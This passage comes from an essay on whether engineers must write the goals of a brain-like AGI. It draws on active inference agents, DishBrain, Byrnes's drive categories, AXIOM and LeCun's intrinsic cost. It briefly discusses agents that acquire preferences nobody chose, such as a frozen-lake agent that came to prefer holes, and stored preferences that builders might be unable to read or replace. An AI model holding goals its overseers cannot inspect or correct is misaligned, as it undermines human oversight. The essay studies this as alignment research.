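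The controls make it unlikely that the electrodes or the game's layout alone produced the improvement. But the 239 sessions came from only 20 cultures, so they are not independent. Feedback after a miss also lasted forty times as long as feedback after a hit, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of predictability. In a response published in 2023, Fuat Balci and other neuroscientists objected to the words "intelligence" and "sentience". Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, a much weaker requirement than most readers would expect.

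A simpler possible explanation is that four seconds of random stimulation after a miss disrupts the firing pattern that led to it, while a hit leaves the current pattern alone. Patterns that hit the ball would then last longer than patterns that missed, even if the cells represented neither the ball nor a goal. A proponent of the free energy principle could accept this as a description of how cells reduce surprise, but it is very different from an animal planning how to get what it wants.

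Even on the most favourable reading, it was Kagan and colleagues, not the neurons, who made playing well the goal. They themselves put quotation marks around "incorrect" behaviour, and a miss was incorrect only because of the stimulation they chose. That choice played the role of a reward function, although no reward signal reached the cells. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a later comparison with deep reinforcement learning, describes the cultures' activity as consistent with an innate ability to learn, which is different from having an innate goal.

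### The regress argument

A defender of Byrnes's inference can reply that a rule for learning preferences must itself be specified. Sajid and colleagues' agent follows the rule "prefer what you have observed", and Shin and colleagues' agent follows the rule "prefer what the expert would observe next". An agent that had learned its rule from experience would have needed another rule to learn it by. The chain has to end in a rule that the agent did not learn, and an engineer or some automated search has to supply that rule in a machine.

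Data cannot supply the rule that turns it into goals. Given recordings of an expert driver, one program could learn to prefer what the expert does and another could learn to avoid it, and both would model the driving equally well. *Possible principles for aligned structure learning agents*, a more ambitious 2024 proposal, faces the same problem. It notes that in active inference an agent's world model supplies its preferences, and it aims to make progress on alignment through how agents learn such models. A world model could include a good account of what people want, but a con artist has one too, so something else has to make the agent care about what people want.

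The regress argument is sound. Every learning system, even one that only learns to predict the weather, needs a rule that it did not learn. Someone must therefore specify how goals form, but the argument does not establish that anyone must specify what the goals are.

One way to tell a reward function from the counting rule is to swap two outcomes and see whether the rule changes. If a reward function gives 100 points for the frisbee and none for the hole, swapping them changes the function. The counting rule stays the same because it treats all outcomes alike. Unlike an engineer who writes a reward function, one who writes the counting rule therefore doesn't favour some outcomes over others.

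Pólya's urn, a standard example in probability theory, shows how little such a rule can determine. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The proportion of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. An agent that visited the hole and the frisbee in proportion to its past visits to each would acquire its preferences in the same way, so its designer could not predict them from the rule.

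When the rule treats all outcomes alike, the agent can reliably acquire a particular goal only if something else favours that goal. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, the recordings favoured the expert's route. In Beck's proposal, human behaviour and the engineers' small changes would favour some outcomes over others. In DishBrain, the rule for stimulation already treated hits and misses differently. On the frozen lake, only the agent's early experience favoured the hole. Engineers who want a particular goal can therefore leave it out of the program only if they put it into the data or the training environment.

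This makes a practical difference after training. The frozen-lake agent keeps its learned preferences in a table of counts, so an engineer could still find the count for the hole and swap it with the count for the frisbee. The agent that learned from experts stores its preference in a neural network that predicts the next observation, and the network has no entry for the parking place. To make the car stop somewhere else, an engineer would probably need new recordings of drivers who stopped there. A brain-like AGI that learned its preferences this way might not store them anywhere its builders could read or replace them, even though the builders wrote the learning rule.

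### Byrnes's three categories of drive

Byrnes does not expect an AGI to have the same drives as a person. In *Two Subsystems*, he divides the possible contents of a Steering Subsystem into three categories. Category A contains whatever a system needs to become generally intelligent. Category B contains the rest of the human drives, and Category C contains anything else that a programmer might think of. Preference learning affects each of them differently:

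| Category | Byrnes's examples | Does Byrnes expect it in an AGI? | If preferences are learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: needed for intelligence | Curiosity, attention to people and language | Yes | Curiosity could come from the planning formula, but attention to people would need a further source |
| B: other human drives | Love, guilt, sense of justice, hunger, fear of spiders | Only if researchers work out how they function and persuade developers to add them | The AGI might copy the behaviour without having the drive |
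| C: anything else | Increasing a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Yes, by default | Developers could still add such goals, and the AGI might acquire others that nobody chose |

Active inference helps its designers most with Category A, because its planning formula already includes curiosity. Byrnes thinks that designers who did write a curiosity drive could probably switch it off after early training. By then, an AGI trying to invent a solar cell would have learned that looking for new information is useful. But Byrnes warned that curiosity alone might leave an AGI studying the shapes of clouds. Designers could avoid this without writing a drive by raising the AGI where language and people were the most informative things around it.

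For Category B, it matters whether an agent learns what people do or why they do it. An AGI trained on records of human behaviour might comfort someone in distress because people usually do. A person with a drive to comfort others would also want to help in situations the records didn't cover. The sociopaths Byrnes has known had presumably seen plenty of kindness without acquiring the usual social drives, which suggests that exposure to kindness may not be enough to produce those drives.

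Some researchers would copy the brain's drives. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) describes a proposal to reverse-engineer the human brain's main cost functions and install them in AI systems, with changes where desired. Engineers would then have a model to work from, but they would still have to decide what to change and write the result into the machine. The paper itself looks for a more fundamental kind of motivation, one that would give people confidence that an AI values anything at all.

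Byrnes's Category C also includes a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, which he says nobody knows how to implement. Learning from people is the most obvious way to try. The frozen lake example shows the risk of this approach, since the agent's preference for holes was neither a human drive nor something its programmers had asked for.

### What the designers of AXIOM and LeCun's architecture specify

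AXIOM, a game-playing program that a team including Friston presented in 2025, is an example of how active inference researchers get a system to perform a task. It learns simple arcade-style games within 10,000 moves. Its designers built in the assumption that a scene consists of objects that move in a few simple ways, and AXIOM learns which objects there are and how they affect one another. It also learns to predict when the game will award or deduct points. It then chooses plans based on both the points and the information it predicts they will yield.

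AXIOM has no critic, and the points do not train a policy by trial and error. In this respect it supports the claim that an agent can do without reinforcement learning. But the games' designers decided which events earn points, and AXIOM's designers built it to prefer points. They could have let it learn its own preferences, as on the frozen lake, but it might then have come to prefer losing.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who is sceptical of both language models and reinforcement learning as routes to human-level AI, proposed an alternative in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In his design, one module learns a world model and another proposes actions. A third, the cost module, assigns a cost to each predicted situation, and the system looks for the actions with the lowest total cost. Engineers write one part of this module, the intrinsic cost, and learning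 cannot change it. LeCun wants it fixed so that the system's behaviour does not drift in harmful directions. He compares a high intrinsic cost to pain and a low one to pleasure. The other part of the module, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs.

Apart from the minus sign, LeCun's intrinsic cost is very close to the reward function that Byrnes expects in the source code of a brain-like AGI. Byrnes agrees that such a system would have an intrinsic cost, but he objected in a 2023 reply that LeCun had not explained how to write one that would make the system safe. Because the cost is fixed, the system cannot unlearn it, even if it is badly written.

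LeCun has also argued for guardrails, which are goals that rule out dangerous behaviour. These cannot be a machine's only goals. In one test, Sajid and colleagues penalised agents for reaching the hole but did not reward them for reaching the frisbee. The agents that planned with a model could not tell which of two squares was the hole, so they avoided both and never reached the frisbee.

Later work from LeCun's research programme specifies goals differently. V-JEPA 2, which his group at Meta released in 2025, learned a world model from more than a million hours of video. To make a robot arm move an object, someone gives the system a picture of the desired result, and the system searches for actions that should make its view resemble the picture. The engineers wrote the method of comparison, but whoever supplies the picture sets the goal. A goal of this kind is more like the goal states in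 Monty than an innate drive.

### Whether engineers must write the goals or will choose to

An agent can acquire a goal that nobody wrote, as the hole-seeking agent did. But engineers who leave an AGI's goals entirely to learning cannot rely on getting the ones they want.

The claim that engineers will choose to write the goals is a prediction about people, and commercial pressure partly supports it. A company that pays for an AGI to run a factory will not want to wait to see whether the AGI learns that goal. Sajid and colleagues themselves say that a designer can make an active inference agent solve a standard task by giving it a preference for the reward, and AXIOM's designers did much the same.

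But the same pressure does not require anyone to write the goal by hand. Builders of a brain-like AGI might train a reward model on people's judgments, as language model developers do, because recognising a good answer is easier than writing a rule for one. They would choose the judges and the examples, and learning would produce the rule used to train the system.

How far engineers could rely on this depends on the task. Recordings work well when people can already do the task, such as driving a car out of a valley. They are much less useful for a task nobody has done, such as building a habitat on Mars out of parts that do not exist yet. Human judges could still assess the results if they understood them. Otherwise, engineers would need a standard that does not depend on examples or judges, such as checkmate, which AlphaZero's programmers used.
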